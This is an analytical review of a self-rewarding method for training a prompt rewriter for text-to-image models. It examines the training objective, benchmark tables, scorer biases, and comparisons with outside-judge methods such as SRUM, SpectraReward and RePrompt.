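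Yang and colleagues combine both kinds of training in one objective. With the two KL terms abbreviated, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\,r\,\sim\,p_{\theta_t}}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{rewriting}}+\mathbb{E}_{R,\,E\,\sim\,p_{\theta_t}}\big[E(y,R)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{judging}}$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights at the start of the round, $R$ is a written evaluation and $E$ is the model's rating of it. The formula suggests that training raises the picture scores and the evaluation ratings directly. Taken literally, it wouldn't raise either. The rewrites, scores, evaluations and ratings all come from the old weights $\theta_t$, so the two reward terms stay constant while the new weights change. Only the KL terms would respond, and the best solution would be to copy the reference model. The formula works as a statement of aims, but the DPO loss does the training.

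The model generates and scores all the candidates for a round before training begins. The scores are used to select the pairs but not in the calculations that follow. Gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, don't pass through the scores or the pictures. The rewriting pairs therefore reward the model for writing prompts that resemble past winners, not directly for giving a picture a higher score. The evaluation pairs are different because the text they make more likely includes the score.

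The judge changes only between rounds. The warm-up model scores every picture in the first round, and the model trained in the first round scores those in the second. No training uses the final model's scores. The judge's "self-improvement" can therefore affect the rewriter only in the second round.

Updating the judge can also do harm. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a text experiment with deliberately corrupted labels. After the first update, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points when the judge kept changing, but by only 0.1 when it was frozen.

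### How online training differs

Online methods generate new answers as the model changes. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes how far that reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

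The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the answer. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward and uses that prediction as the baseline. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory the second network would need.

GRPO also multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's. This ratio makes the objective depend on the new weights, unlike the combined formula above. A limit on the ratio discourages large updates. GRPO normally keeps the KL term, though some later work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leaves it out.

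The invented totals have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. With these totals, the two methods would treat the eight rewrites as follows.

| Total score | Number of rewrites | Use in DPO | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | Winner | +1.5 |
| 12 | 2 | None | +1.0 |
| 10 | 1 | None | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | None | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | None | −1.0 |
| 7 | 1 | Loser | −1.5 |

GRPO learns from seven of the eight rewrites and accounts for how much their scores differ. It usually needs larger groups because it calculates a separate baseline from each one. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question. They also updated the model only once before sampling again, so the answers always came from a nearly current model. In the image loop, the first round could make 1,250 updates on rewriting pairs that the warm-up model wrote.

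Old pairs become less useful as training proceeds because they correct habits that the model may no longer have. Shao and colleagues compared two versions of a simpler method, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers to mathematics questions. The version that kept generating new answers did about as well as the other at first and clearly better later. Shao and colleagues classify DPO as offline, but their comparison did not test it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* classifies DPO in repeated rounds as an online method because each round starts with answers from the current model. Yang and colleagues' procedure has only two rounds, so it renews its answers just once.

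Working offline has practical advantages for images. All the drawing and scoring can run in large batches before training starts, whereas GRPO would have to draw and score new pictures throughout. GRPO would also require choosing which weights the judge uses. If the judge always used the latest weights, the reward would change with every update, and rewards from different points in training would not be comparable. Scoring with a frozen copy and replacing it from time to time would avoid this, but would require holding another model in memory.

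### Why the number of candidates matters

Yang and colleagues repeated the first round with two, four and eight rewrites per prompt and measured the results with automatic scorers that they had not used to compute the reward.

| Rewrites per prompt | Aesthetic score | PickScore | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 5.95 | 20.79 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6.03 | 20.65 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 6.16 | 20.78 | 0.23 |
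| 8 | 6.31 | 20.81 | 0.24 |

The aesthetic score rose with the number of candidates and showed no sign of levelling off at eight. With only two candidates, PickScore fell below the warm-up model's, so by this measure a round of self-rewarding training made the rewriter worse. Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit of more candidates to a wider gap between winner and loser, which they say makes the training more effective.

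Since DPO ignores the size of the gap, a wider gap can help only indirectly, for example by making the labels more reliable. If the totals follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest differ on average by 1.1 standard deviations with two candidates, 2.1 with four and 2.8 with eight. If half of the variance in the totals is random noise, then at these average gaps the winner is the better rewrite about 79% of the time with two candidates, 93% with four and 98% with eight. This calculation leaves out systematic errors, such as a picture coming first because the judge consistently overrates pictures of its kind.

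The best and worst rewrites in a larger group also tend to be further from the average. On the same assumption, the best of two rewrites lies 0.6 standard deviations above the model's average, and the best of eight lies 1.4 above it. Training on the best of eight therefore uses rewrites that the model rarely produces, rather than ones slightly better than usual. Sampling temperature also matters, because if it is too low, the eight rewrites may be nearly identical and their scores will differ little.

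The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. The method discards a prompt when all its candidates receive the same total, which is more likely with two candidates than with eight, so the run with two probably trained on fewer pairs. The run with eight also used four times as many pictures. A fairer comparison would use the same number of pictures in both runs, for example two rewrites for each of 40,000 prompts against eight for each of 10,000. Yang and colleagues report one result for each setting and no measure of how much it would vary if they repeated the training, so the steady rise in aesthetic score is better evidence than the small differences in PickScore.

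## Reading the reported results

Most of the evidence for the finished method comes from automatic scorers. Yang and colleagues tested it on 2,000 plain prompts that Cao and colleagues had set aside for testing BeautifulPrompt. They compared it with the raw prompts, BeautifulPrompt, expansions by ChatGPT, and MagicPrompt, which was trained on prompts from the website Lexica and continues the user's text without rewriting it.

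| Source of the prompt | Aesthetic score | PickScore | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prompt | 5.50 | 20.74 | 0.27 |
| MagicPrompt | 5.79 | 20.11 | 0.22 |
| ChatGPT | 5.92 | 20.73 | 0.25 |
| BeautifulPrompt | 6.52 | 20.84 | 0.24 |
| Self-rewarding model, after warm-up | 5.95 | 20.79 | 0.25 |
| After round one | 6.31 | 20.81 | 0.24 |
| After round two | 6.59 | 20.86 | 0.24 |

The aesthetic score rose by 1.09 points between the raw prompts and the second round. The warm-up contributed 0.45 of this and the self-rewarding rounds 0.64. PickScore rose by only 0.07 in the self-rewarding rounds. A third round with 5,000 more examples brought the aesthetic score to 6.60 and left the other two measures unchanged. Yang and colleagues cite this as a sign that the model doesn't collapse with more training, but it also means the improvement had stopped.

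The self-rewarding loop's lead over BeautifulPrompt is small, at 0.07 for the aesthetic score and 0.02 for PickScore. But BeautifulPrompt had an advantage on both measures because its training reward was a prediction of those two scores. The loop matched it without using either scorer in its reward, which is the most impressive result in the table. The scorers aren't fully independent of the method, though, because the warm-up data are linked to both.

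All twelve figures for the raw prompts and the three competing methods are identical to those that Cao and colleagues published. Yang and colleagues say they ran the other models from their public weights, but newly generated images would be unlikely to reproduce every average exactly. They probably copied the numbers. If so, a difference in image settings could explain a gap of 0.07.

The reported results have no error bars. If the aesthetic score varies by 0.5 from picture to picture, the difference between two averages of 2,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.016, so a lead of 0.07 is too large to be chance variation between pictures. If PickScore varies by 1 point, the standard error is about 0.03, so a lead of 0.02 could easily be chance. Neither calculation includes variation between training runs, which could be larger.

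The other test used prompts from DiffusionDB, where the plain prompts are simplified versions of ones that people had engineered.

| Source of the prompt | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Human-engineered prompt | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| NeuroPrompts | 6.27 | Not given |
| Promptist | 6.26 | 0.26 |
| Self-rewarding model, after round two | 6.57 | 0.26 |

The 0.3 lead over Promptist is more convincing, because Promptist's reward also included the aesthetic score. However, Promptist and NeuroPrompts are both built on GPT-2, and the self-rewarding model is about 70 times the size of Promptist. A model that large might have beaten them with any reasonable reward. The first two rows come from Hao and colleagues, so the table combines separate evaluations. It also leaves out PickScore, although Rosenman and colleagues reported it for NeuroPrompts.

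### What the aesthetic score measures

The aesthetic predictor uses only the picture, not the prompt, to estimate how people would rate it from 1 to 10 if asked how much they like it. The earlier rewriters used a predictor from LAION, an organisation that publishes open image datasets, and Yang and colleagues presumably used the same one.

Kirstain and colleagues tested how well such a predictor picks pictures that people like. They generated 100 pictures for each of 100 prompts and had several scorers choose the best. Human raters preferred PickScore's choice to the aesthetic predictor's 85.1% of the time, and to a random picture from the same set 82.0% of the time, so choosing by aesthetic score appeared no better than choosing at random.

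The predictor also scores some styles and subjects higher than others. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit covering about 330,000 artworks, found that the predictor gave its highest ratings to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by western and Japanese artists. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) quotes the audit's conclusion that the predictor comes closer to measuring photorealism than aesthetic quality. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), from a team that built a competing scorer, found instead that the predictor overrates anime and casual snapshots. On the team's benchmark, the predictor's scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3.

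These findings conflict on which kinds of pictures the predictor favours, but they all make it a poor substitute for asking people. The rise from 5.50 to 6.59 is a large shift towards pictures that the predictor scores highly, but it doesn't measure how much more people like them.

### Converting PickScore into a preference rate

PickScore does use the prompt, and its scale has a direct interpretation. Kirstain and colleagues define the score of image $i$ for prompt $x$, and the probability that a user prefers one image to another, as

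$$s(x,i)=T\,E_{\mathrm{txt}}(x)\cdot E_{\mathrm{img}}(i),\qquad P(i_1\succ i_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(s(x,i_1)-s(x,i_2)\big)$$

$E_{\mathrm{txt}}$ and $E_{\mathrm{img}}$ turn the text and the image into lists of numbers, and $T$ is a multiplier learned in training. The second formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, so one point of PickScore is one logit (one unit of the natural log of the odds). Scores near 21 fit this scale because models of this type usually multiply a similarity of about 0.2 by a $T$ of about 100.

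The gain of 0.12 over raw prompts therefore implies a preference rate of $\sigma(0.12)$, or 53%. The gain of 0.07 over the warm-up model implies 51.7%, and the lead of 0.02 over BeautifulPrompt implies 50.5%. MagicPrompt's pictures score 0.63 below those from raw prompts, so they would be preferred only 35% of the time.

These rates are approximate because they come from averages. If half the prompts gained 2 points and the other half lost 1.76, the average gain would still be 0.12, but the new pictures would win 51% of the time. Such a rewriter would help some users a great deal and give others worse pictures, so the spread of the changes matters as much as their average, but Yang and colleagues report only the average.

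*HPSv3* (2025), which introduces a rival scorer, reports that PickScore's accuracy was 14.2 percentage points lower on a newer, wider test set than on an older one. It also found that PickScore ranks weaker image models well but struggles with mid-range ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is weak by current standards, so this criticism matters less here.

### Why the CLIP score fell

The CLIP score fell from 0.27 to 0.24, which could mean that the rewriter loses part of what the user asked for. Cao and colleagues, whose model shows the same fall, consider it natural because they compare each picture with the user's original prompt, which gives pictures made from that prompt an obvious advantage.

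Richer pictures can also score lower without losing the subject. CLIP represents the whole picture as one list of numbers, so in a picture of an astronaut riding a horse in front of a glowing nebula, the nebula and the painting style affect those numbers, though neither appears in "Astronaut rides horse". The DiffusionDB results support this explanation. Human-engineered prompts score 0.26 there, against 0.28 for the plain versions, although their writers presumably kept the subject they wanted.

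Some of the fall probably reflects real losses. The rewrite of "Astronaut rides horse" adds "horses in background", which the user never mentioned. Another user asked for "Lakeside mountains, in minecraft", and Yang and colleagues present the detailed picture from the rewritten prompt as an improvement on a flat, uninteresting one. But Minecraft itself looks flat and blocky, so a user might reasonably prefer the original.

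The formula used to train Promptist is one way to weigh the loss in text match against the better looks. Applied to the averages, its penalty for poor text match grows from 0.2 points at a CLIP score of 0.27 to 0.8 at 0.24. The aesthetic gain of 1.09 points exceeds this 0.6-point increase, so the rewriter still improves the total score. For the warm-up model, the aesthetic gain of 0.45 barely exceeds the added penalty of 0.4. Hao and colleagues chose these weights, however, and a user who needs an exact scene would give text match more weight.

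Training can shift this balance. In *Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), giving the CLIP score more weight in the reward raised that score significantly but lowered the aesthetic score and PickScore. Yang and colleagues could have had people check whether each requested object and relation appears in the picture, to find out how much of the drop came from lost content.

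### Self-reward against a fixed judge

The experiment most relevant to self-reward compares it with a fixed judge. Yang and colleagues report it alongside runs in which they removed one of the reward's three scales.

| Scales in the reward | Judge | Aesthetic score | PickScore | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Self | 6.59 | 20.86 | 0.24 |
| No preference scale | Self | 6.59 | 20.73 | 0.24 |
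| No alignment scale | Self | 6.61 | 20.79 | 0.22 |
| No aesthetics scale | Self | 6.49 | 20.76 | 0.24 |
| All three | Fixed | 6.26 | 20.73 | 0.24 |

Removing the aesthetics scale lowered the aesthetic score by only 0.10, as one would expect if the preference scale already covers looks. Without the preference scale, PickScore fell to the level of raw prompts. The alignment scale seems to work too, since the CLIP score fell to 0.22 without it.

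Self-reward beat the fixed judge by 0.33 on the aesthetic score and 0.13 on PickScore. Yang and colleagues attribute this advantage to a judge that improves along with the rewriter, but their own test of the judge offers little support for that explanation. They measured how often the judge agreed with users' choices on the Pick-a-Pic test set, for which Kirstain and colleagues had published other results.

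| Judge | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|
| VILA-1.5 before warm-up | 48.0% |
| Random baseline | 56.8% |
| After warm-up | 66.1% |
| After round one | 66.4% |
| Human annotators | 68.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% |

The warm-up raised the judge's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, and the first self-rewarding round raised it by another 0.3. On the 500-pair test set, 0.3 points is one and a half pairs (a tie can earn half credit). The standard error of each accuracy is about 2 points, so the judge may have improved slightly in that round or not at all.

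After the warm-up, the judge was already close to the human annotators, if Yang and colleagues used the same scoring rule, which they don't state. Under that rule, a judge that called every pair a tie would score at least 50%, which is more than the untrained model scored. The untrained model was therefore too inaccurate to supply its own reward, and nearly all of the judge's measured skill came from the examples that VILA-40B wrote.

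The cause of the 0.33 gap is therefore unclear. Yang and colleagues don't specify which model served as the fixed judge, how many rounds the fixed-judge run lasted, or whether it included training on evaluations. In their first self-rewarding round, the warm-up model scores every picture, so that round already amounts to training with a fixed judge. It reached 6.31, higher than the 6.26 of the fixed-judge run.

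If the fixed judge was a frozen copy of the warm-up model, the lower figure has two likely explanations. The fixed run may have stopped after one round and differed from 6.31 by chance, in which case the paper is comparing two rounds of training with one. Or it may have lasted two rounds, and the second made the rewriter slightly worse. If the fixed judge was a different model, it may have been a poor judge. VILA-1.5 without the warm-up would also count as a fixed judge, and training on its scores would be unlikely to work.

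The updated judge could also have helped in a way that the accuracy test misses. If the first round made it favour dramatic, detailed pictures more strongly, the second round would raise the aesthetic score even if the judge agreed with people no more than before. The results fit this explanation, since the second round added 0.28 to the aesthetic score and only 0.05 to PickScore. But the gains could also have come from giving the rewriter twice as many prompts and more updates.

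A cleaner experiment would start both runs from the warm-up model, give them the same prompts, rounds and evaluation training, and freeze only the copy that scores the pictures. Repeating each run a few times would show whether 0.33 is larger than the usual variation between repeats. Other studies compare self-judging with outside judging more carefully, but the question is still open for this method.

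### What the volunteers preferred

Yang and colleagues also showed pairs of pictures to 20 volunteers and asked which they found more appealing. The final model's pictures won 54.7% of comparisons with the warm-up model and 60.9% of comparisons with raw prompts. Ties were counted separately, and the final model lost at most 28.9% of its comparisons with the warm-up model, so its lead is wider than a win rate of 55% suggests. If each tie counts as half a win, the final model scores at least 63% against the warm-up model and at least 69% against raw prompts.

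This is the best evidence that the self-rewarding rounds produced pictures people like more. The preference is much stronger than the 51.7% and 53% implied by PickScore. One likely reason is that the volunteers judged appeal, while PickScore also depends on the prompt. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the volunteers saw the prompt. If they didn't, then for a prompt asking for an astronaut riding a horse, a picture of one standing beside the horse could win just as easily.

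The number of prompts and comparisons is also missing, so a reader can't calculate a margin of error. Cao and colleagues gave more detail about their study, in which ten experts saw 200 raw prompts and chose among pictures for each. BeautifulPrompt won more than 57% of the time against each baseline. No volunteers compared the self-rewarding model with BeautifulPrompt, Promptist or the run with the fixed judge, so the human evidence covers the method's own progress but not whether it beats the alternatives.

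### Repeated words, length and fixed tags

The rewrites rely heavily on a few words. In the rewrites of the BeautifulPrompt test set, "fantasy" appears 2,291 times, "intricate" 2,146 times, "portrait" 1,604 times and "beautiful" 1,211 times. The set has 2,000 prompts, so the first two words appear more than once per prompt on average. The astronaut rewrite, for example, contains both "intricate detail" and "intricate details". The team generated the test rewrites with beam search, which may add to the repetition because it looks for high-probability text and tends to favour stock phrases.

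The repeated terms matter to users who want something else, such as a plain product photograph. The warm-up data contain many of the same terms, and Yang and colleagues don't give separate counts for the warm-up model. Those counts would show whether self-reward made the repetition worse.

Most rewrites are 30 to 40 words long, and the gain in aesthetic score grows with length. The extra length may cause the gain, or some subjects may leave more room for elaboration and so lead to both longer rewrites and larger gains. Cutting the same rewrites to different lengths would distinguish between these explanations.

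To check whether the model merely adds popular words, Yang and colleagues combined common terms into six sets of tags and attached each set to the raw prompts.

| Tags added to the raw prompt | Aesthetic score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.50 | 20.74 |
| artstation, highly detailed, elegant | 5.80 | 20.81 |
| 8k, trending on artstation, concept art | 5.75 | 20.73 |
| digital painting, intricate, fantasy | 5.92 | 20.68 |
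| illustration, smooth, fantasy | 5.67 | 20.59 |
| portrait, beautiful, illustration | 5.75 | 20.69 |
| realistic, dramatic, high quality | 5.59 | 20.82 |
| Trained rewriter | 6.59 | 20.86 |

No set of added words comes near the rewriter's aesthetic score, but adding "realistic, dramatic, high quality" to every prompt raises PickScore to 20.82 without any training. This achieves two-thirds of the rewriter's gain over raw prompts and slightly exceeds the model's score after its first round.

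The two sets that contain "fantasy", the rewriter's most frequent word, have the lowest PickScores, below that of the raw prompt. The set with both "fantasy" and "intricate" has the highest aesthetic score of the six. The rewriter's frequent words therefore seem to suit the aesthetic predictor better than they suit users, and the rest of each rewrite has to make up for the lower PickScore. Kirstain and colleagues found something similar with a different image model. Pictures from plain prompts lost to PickScore's choice 71.4% of the time, while those from prompts with random stock phrases lost 82.0%.

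The tag test could also have used a stronger baseline. Yang and colleagues combined terms at random into sets of only three, while the rewrites run to dozens of words. A stronger baseline would be a fixed string of about 25 words, chosen because it scored well on separate prompts. If that string came close to 6.59, there would be little reason to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write a new one for each prompt.

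### One image model from 2022

All of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Cao and colleagues also tried their rewriter on three related image models, and with one of them, Deliberate, most of the pictures they examined improved. Yang and colleagues report no such test, so their rewriter may have learned to make changes that help only with one old text encoder.

*PRISM* (2026), a later self-rewarding method, uses a much newer image model, Flux.2-klein 4B. With that model, Promptist's rewrites gave a CLIP score of 0.287 and an aesthetic score of 6.13, compared with 0.26 and 6.26 in the DiffusionDB table. The comparison is rough because the test prompts may differ, but a newer image model may depict the subject more accurately when the prompt is full of style terms.

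In their limitations section, Yang and colleagues mention only that they lacked the computing power for larger models. In an appendix, they acknowledge that a self-rewarding model could become biased or overfit, and they list the image model's biases and the quality of the data among the possible causes. They offer the third training round as evidence against this risk, but steady averages on the same three scorers can't rule out a bias that those scorers share with the judge.

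## Choosing between the model itself and an outside judge

The comparison with a fixed judge in Yang and colleagues' paper doesn't settle whether the model itself or an outside judge should score the pictures. Other groups have trained rewriters on outside scores, and some have trained image models on scores those models produced themselves. Their experiments help separate two features of self-reward that can occur independently: the judge shares weights with the model being trained, and the judge changes during training.

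### Rewriters trained on outside scores

In *RePrompt*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to reason about a scene in writing and then produce a new prompt. The image model, FLUX.1-dev, stayed fixed. Half of each picture's score came from ImageReward, a scorer trained on human preferences, and half from GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model. The rewriter also gained a point for using the right output format and another for keeping the prompt between 15 and 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and lost a point for each failure. They trained it with GRPO on groups of four rewrites.

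The main test was GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts that specify objects, counts, colours and positions. An object detector checks whether each picture matches the prompt.

| Source of the prompt | GenEval, overall (%) | GenEval, positions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prompt | 66 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 68 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 72 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after warm-up | 69 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning without warm-up | 72 | 41 |
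| Warm-up, then reinforcement learning | 76 | 62 |

Training on outside scores raised the warm-up model's score by 7 points, using only 1,000 prompts. The whole training took about six hours on eight A100 processors. The gain somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Wu and colleagues built their training prompts from templates modelled on GenEval's, so the rewriter was trained on prompts similar in form to the test's. On T2I-CompBench, which has more complex scenes, the rewriter's spatial score rose from 0.249 to 0.330, but its texture score didn't improve.

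The rewriter also raised GenEval scores for image models that were not used in its training, from 69% to 75% with Stable Diffusion 3 and from 54% to 62% with PixArt-Σ.

In *PromptEnhancer* (2025), a team at the Chinese company Tencent trained both a rewriter and a judge, AlignEvaluator. The judge assesses a picture on 24 points, including negation, counting, hand movements, layout and lettering, and returns one number as the reward. The team trained it on pictures with annotated scores for each point. The rewriter's warm-up used 485,119 examples, about three times as many as Yang and colleagues used. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote several candidate rewrites for each prompt, and professional annotators chose among the resulting pictures. The team then used GRPO to train the rewriter on about 50,000 more prompts, with Tencent's HunyuanImage 2.1 as the fixed image model.

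The team reports that pictures matched their prompts better across many of these points. It also calls the rewriter universal, but annotators chose the rewrites based on pictures from Tencent's own image model, so the warm-up data favour wording that suits that model. The judge has a similar weakness. It learned from rewritten prompts and their pictures, but during the rewriter's training it compares pictures with the user's original prompt. Original prompts are shorter and less specific, so the judge may be less accurate with them.

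Training on an outside judge's scores can clearly produce a good rewriter, even a small one. But neither project trained the same rewriter on its own scores, so direct comparisons have to come from models that generate the images themselves.

### The gap between seeing and drawing

A unified multimodal model, which can both understand and generate images, often recognises an error that it could not avoid making. Asked for an astronaut riding a horse, it may draw the astronaut beside the horse, then correctly answer that the astronaut is not riding. It needs to identify only one relation to notice the error, but it has to make every part of the picture fit together to draw the scene correctly. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the gap between understanding and generation to training that prioritises understanding, and to interference between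 the two tasks when a model learns them together.

Self-reward can use this gap because the model draws several pictures and learns from the better ones. If it gets a scene right 10% of the time, a group of 16 independent attempts has an 81% chance of containing at least one correct picture. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance falls to 15%, so most groups contain no correct picture to learn from.

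*SRUM* (Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to BAGEL, an open unified model. BAGEL first draws pictures for a set of prompts. Its understanding module then scores the regions that matter to the prompt from −1 to 1, with a written reason, and scores the whole picture for composition. A separate segmentation model proposes the regions, but BAGEL assigns all the scores. The understanding module stays frozen throughout.

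Jin and colleagues use the scores as weights when BAGEL trains on its own pictures. If both terms of their loss average over the picture in the same way, they combine into

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[(\alpha R+\lambda_c)\,\big(v_\theta-(\epsilon-x_0)\big)^2\Big]$$

$x_0$ is the compressed picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $v_\theta$ is the model's prediction of the difference between them. $R$ is the score of a region and $\alpha$ is the global score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The constant $\lambda_c$, which Jin and colleagues set at 0.5, keeps the model close to its original pictures. The model is trained to reproduce regions with a positive weight and to move away from those with a negative weight.

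Suppose a picture with a global score of 1 contains a badly distorted horse that scores −0.9. The weight on the horse is $-0.9+0.5=-0.4$, so training discourages it. If the same horse appears in a poorly composed picture with a global score of 0.4, the weight is $-0.36+0.5=0.14$, so training mildly encourages it. A poor global score therefore weakens the correction of local errors, and it cannot produce a negative weight on its own.

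On T2I-CompBench, BAGEL's score rose from 82.18 to 86.55, or from 84.46 to 88.37 when it reasoned in writing before drawing. Jin and colleagues' abstract reports the gain as 82.18 to 88.37, which compares the starting score without written reasoning to the final score with it. Qwen2.5-VL, an outside vision-language model, scored these pictures. Older automatic measures showed smaller gains, and the average of the six GenEval categories rose only from 84.7% to 85.3%.

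Some of the improvement came from training on BAGEL's own pictures rather than from the scores. On T2I-ReasonBench, which tests prompts that require reasoning, the original model scored 43.82. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pictures raised this to 45.37, and fine-tuning weighted by the scores reached 46.75. The scores contributed a little under half of the total gain.

Jin and colleagues also replaced BAGEL's judgements with those of outside models. With the global score included, the T2I-CompBench result was 87.52 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge, 88.01 with Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 88.37 with BAGEL itself. Leaving out the global score lowered the 32B judge's result to 85.53, so what the judge assessed mattered far more than which model did the judging. BAGEL had a small lead of 0.36 over the larger judge even though the benchmark's scorer belongs to the same family as the two outside judges,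 which might have given them an advantage.

### Scoring a picture by how well it predicts the prompt

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, avoid asking the judge for a score. Their reward, SpectraReward, measures how probable the original prompt is as a text to accompany the picture:

$$R(x,i)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\log p_M(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},i)$$

The prompt $x$ consists of tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$, $i$ is the picture, and $p_M$ gives the probabilities from the judge $M$. The judge receives the picture and the correct prompt, and calculates the probability of each token given the picture and the preceding tokens. This takes a single pass through the model, generates no text, and gives the same result every time. The reward is the average log-probability of the tokens, which is closer to zero for a better match.

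In an invented example, the prompt is "An astronaut rides a horse", each word is one token, and the model has drawn three pictures. The formula skips the first word.

| Picture | astronaut | rides | a | horse | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronaut on a horse | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.44 |
| Astronaut beside a horse | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.99 |
| Astronaut alone | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −1.48 |

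The first picture's reward is $(\ln 0.60+\ln 0.40+\ln 0.90+\ln 0.80)/4=-0.44$. The second picture scores 0.55 lower, and the word "rides" accounts for 0.52 of this difference. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern with real pictures. When a prompt asked for two cats and the picture showed five, the probability of "Two" fell most.

One might object that some words are easy to predict without any picture. The word "a" is likely before almost any noun, while "astronaut" is rare. This background probability, called the language prior, appears when the log-probability of the prompt is split into two parts:

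$$\log p(x\mid i)=\log p(x)+\log\frac{p(x\mid i)}{p(x)}$$

Only the second part depends on the picture. Training compares pictures drawn from the same prompt, so $\log p(x)$ is the same for all of them and cancels when the group's average is subtracted. Suppose $\log p(x)$ averages −3.45 per word in the example. Removing it changes the three rewards to 3.01, 2.46 and 1.97 but keeps the differences between them the same, so the GRPO advantages are still about +1.25, −0.05 and −1.20.

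The cancellation works only within a group. An unusual prompt can score lower than a common one even if its picture is better, so the raw rewards don't show which prompts the model handles well. In a long prompt, one wrong relation also barely changes the average. If the probability of "rides" falls from 0.40 to 0.05, the reward drops by 0.52 in the short prompt but by only 0.01 in a prompt with 200 scored tokens. Dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the scale, but small variations elsewhere can still hide the error. Huang and colleagues tried normalising each token's score before averaging and found no consistent benefit.

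Their reward also covers only what the prompt states. Their example is "hot coffee", which implies steam without stating it. The reward does not directly measure beauty or safety either.

Pan and colleagues' method, GvU, uses nearly the same reward. They take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which equals $e^{R}$, so the example pictures would score 0.64, 0.37 and 0.23. In this form, the language prior multiplies every score by the same factor, and GRPO removes that factor by dividing by the standard deviation. They trained X-Omni, a unified model, on 50,000 text prompts with its own understanding branch as the judge. Its GenEval score rose from 68% to 81%, and its score on DPG-Bench, a test with long, detailed prompts, rose from 84.1 to 85.7.

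In *PromptEcho*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea with an outside judge, a frozen copy of Qwen3-VL-32B. They give the judge the instruction "Describe this image in detail" before measuring the probability of the prompt. The same model wrote their training prompts, captions of 200 to 400 words, so the judge scores text in its own style. After training, Z-Image's GenEval score rose from 75% to 82%. On captions reserved for testing, a Gemini model rated the trained version's pictures better 61.5% of the time and the original's better 34.7% of the time.

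### Asking for a score can fail

Yang and colleagues' judge gives numerical scores. Huang and colleagues compared numerical scoring with two alternatives. BAGEL apparently acted as its own judge in this comparison, since the last row matches its self-judged run. Huang and colleagues also tested on TIIF-Bench, which has short and long versions of each instruction and uses GPT-4.1 to score the pictures.

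| Reward | GenEval | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the picture shows the prompt | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Probability of the prompt | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Training on the numerical scores made the image model worse on every test. Liu and colleagues found a milder failure with Qwen3-VL-32B. The model trained on requested scores won 28.0% of comparisons with the original model and lost 31.3%. They explain that the judge often gave every image for a prompt the same score, which left no differences to train on.

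These results may not apply to Yang and colleagues' judge, which had learned from about 32,000 example evaluations and averaged three readings on each scale. But they suggest an easy experiment, in which VILA would score each picture by the probability it gives the user's prompt instead of by its alignment score. Eight pictures from eight rewrites would all be compared with the same original prompt, so the language prior would cancel. If each picture were compared with its own rewrite, the prior would not cancel, and the rewriter could raise its reward by writing predictable prompts.

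### BAGEL against eight outside judges

Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL with prompt probability as the reward and changed the judge from run to run. In the version they call Self-SpectraReward, the judge is BAGEL's own understanding branch. The outside judges came from three model families and ranged from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters.

| Judge | GenEval | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|
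| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| Gemma3-12B, before instruction training | 88.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 84.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| BAGEL itself | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

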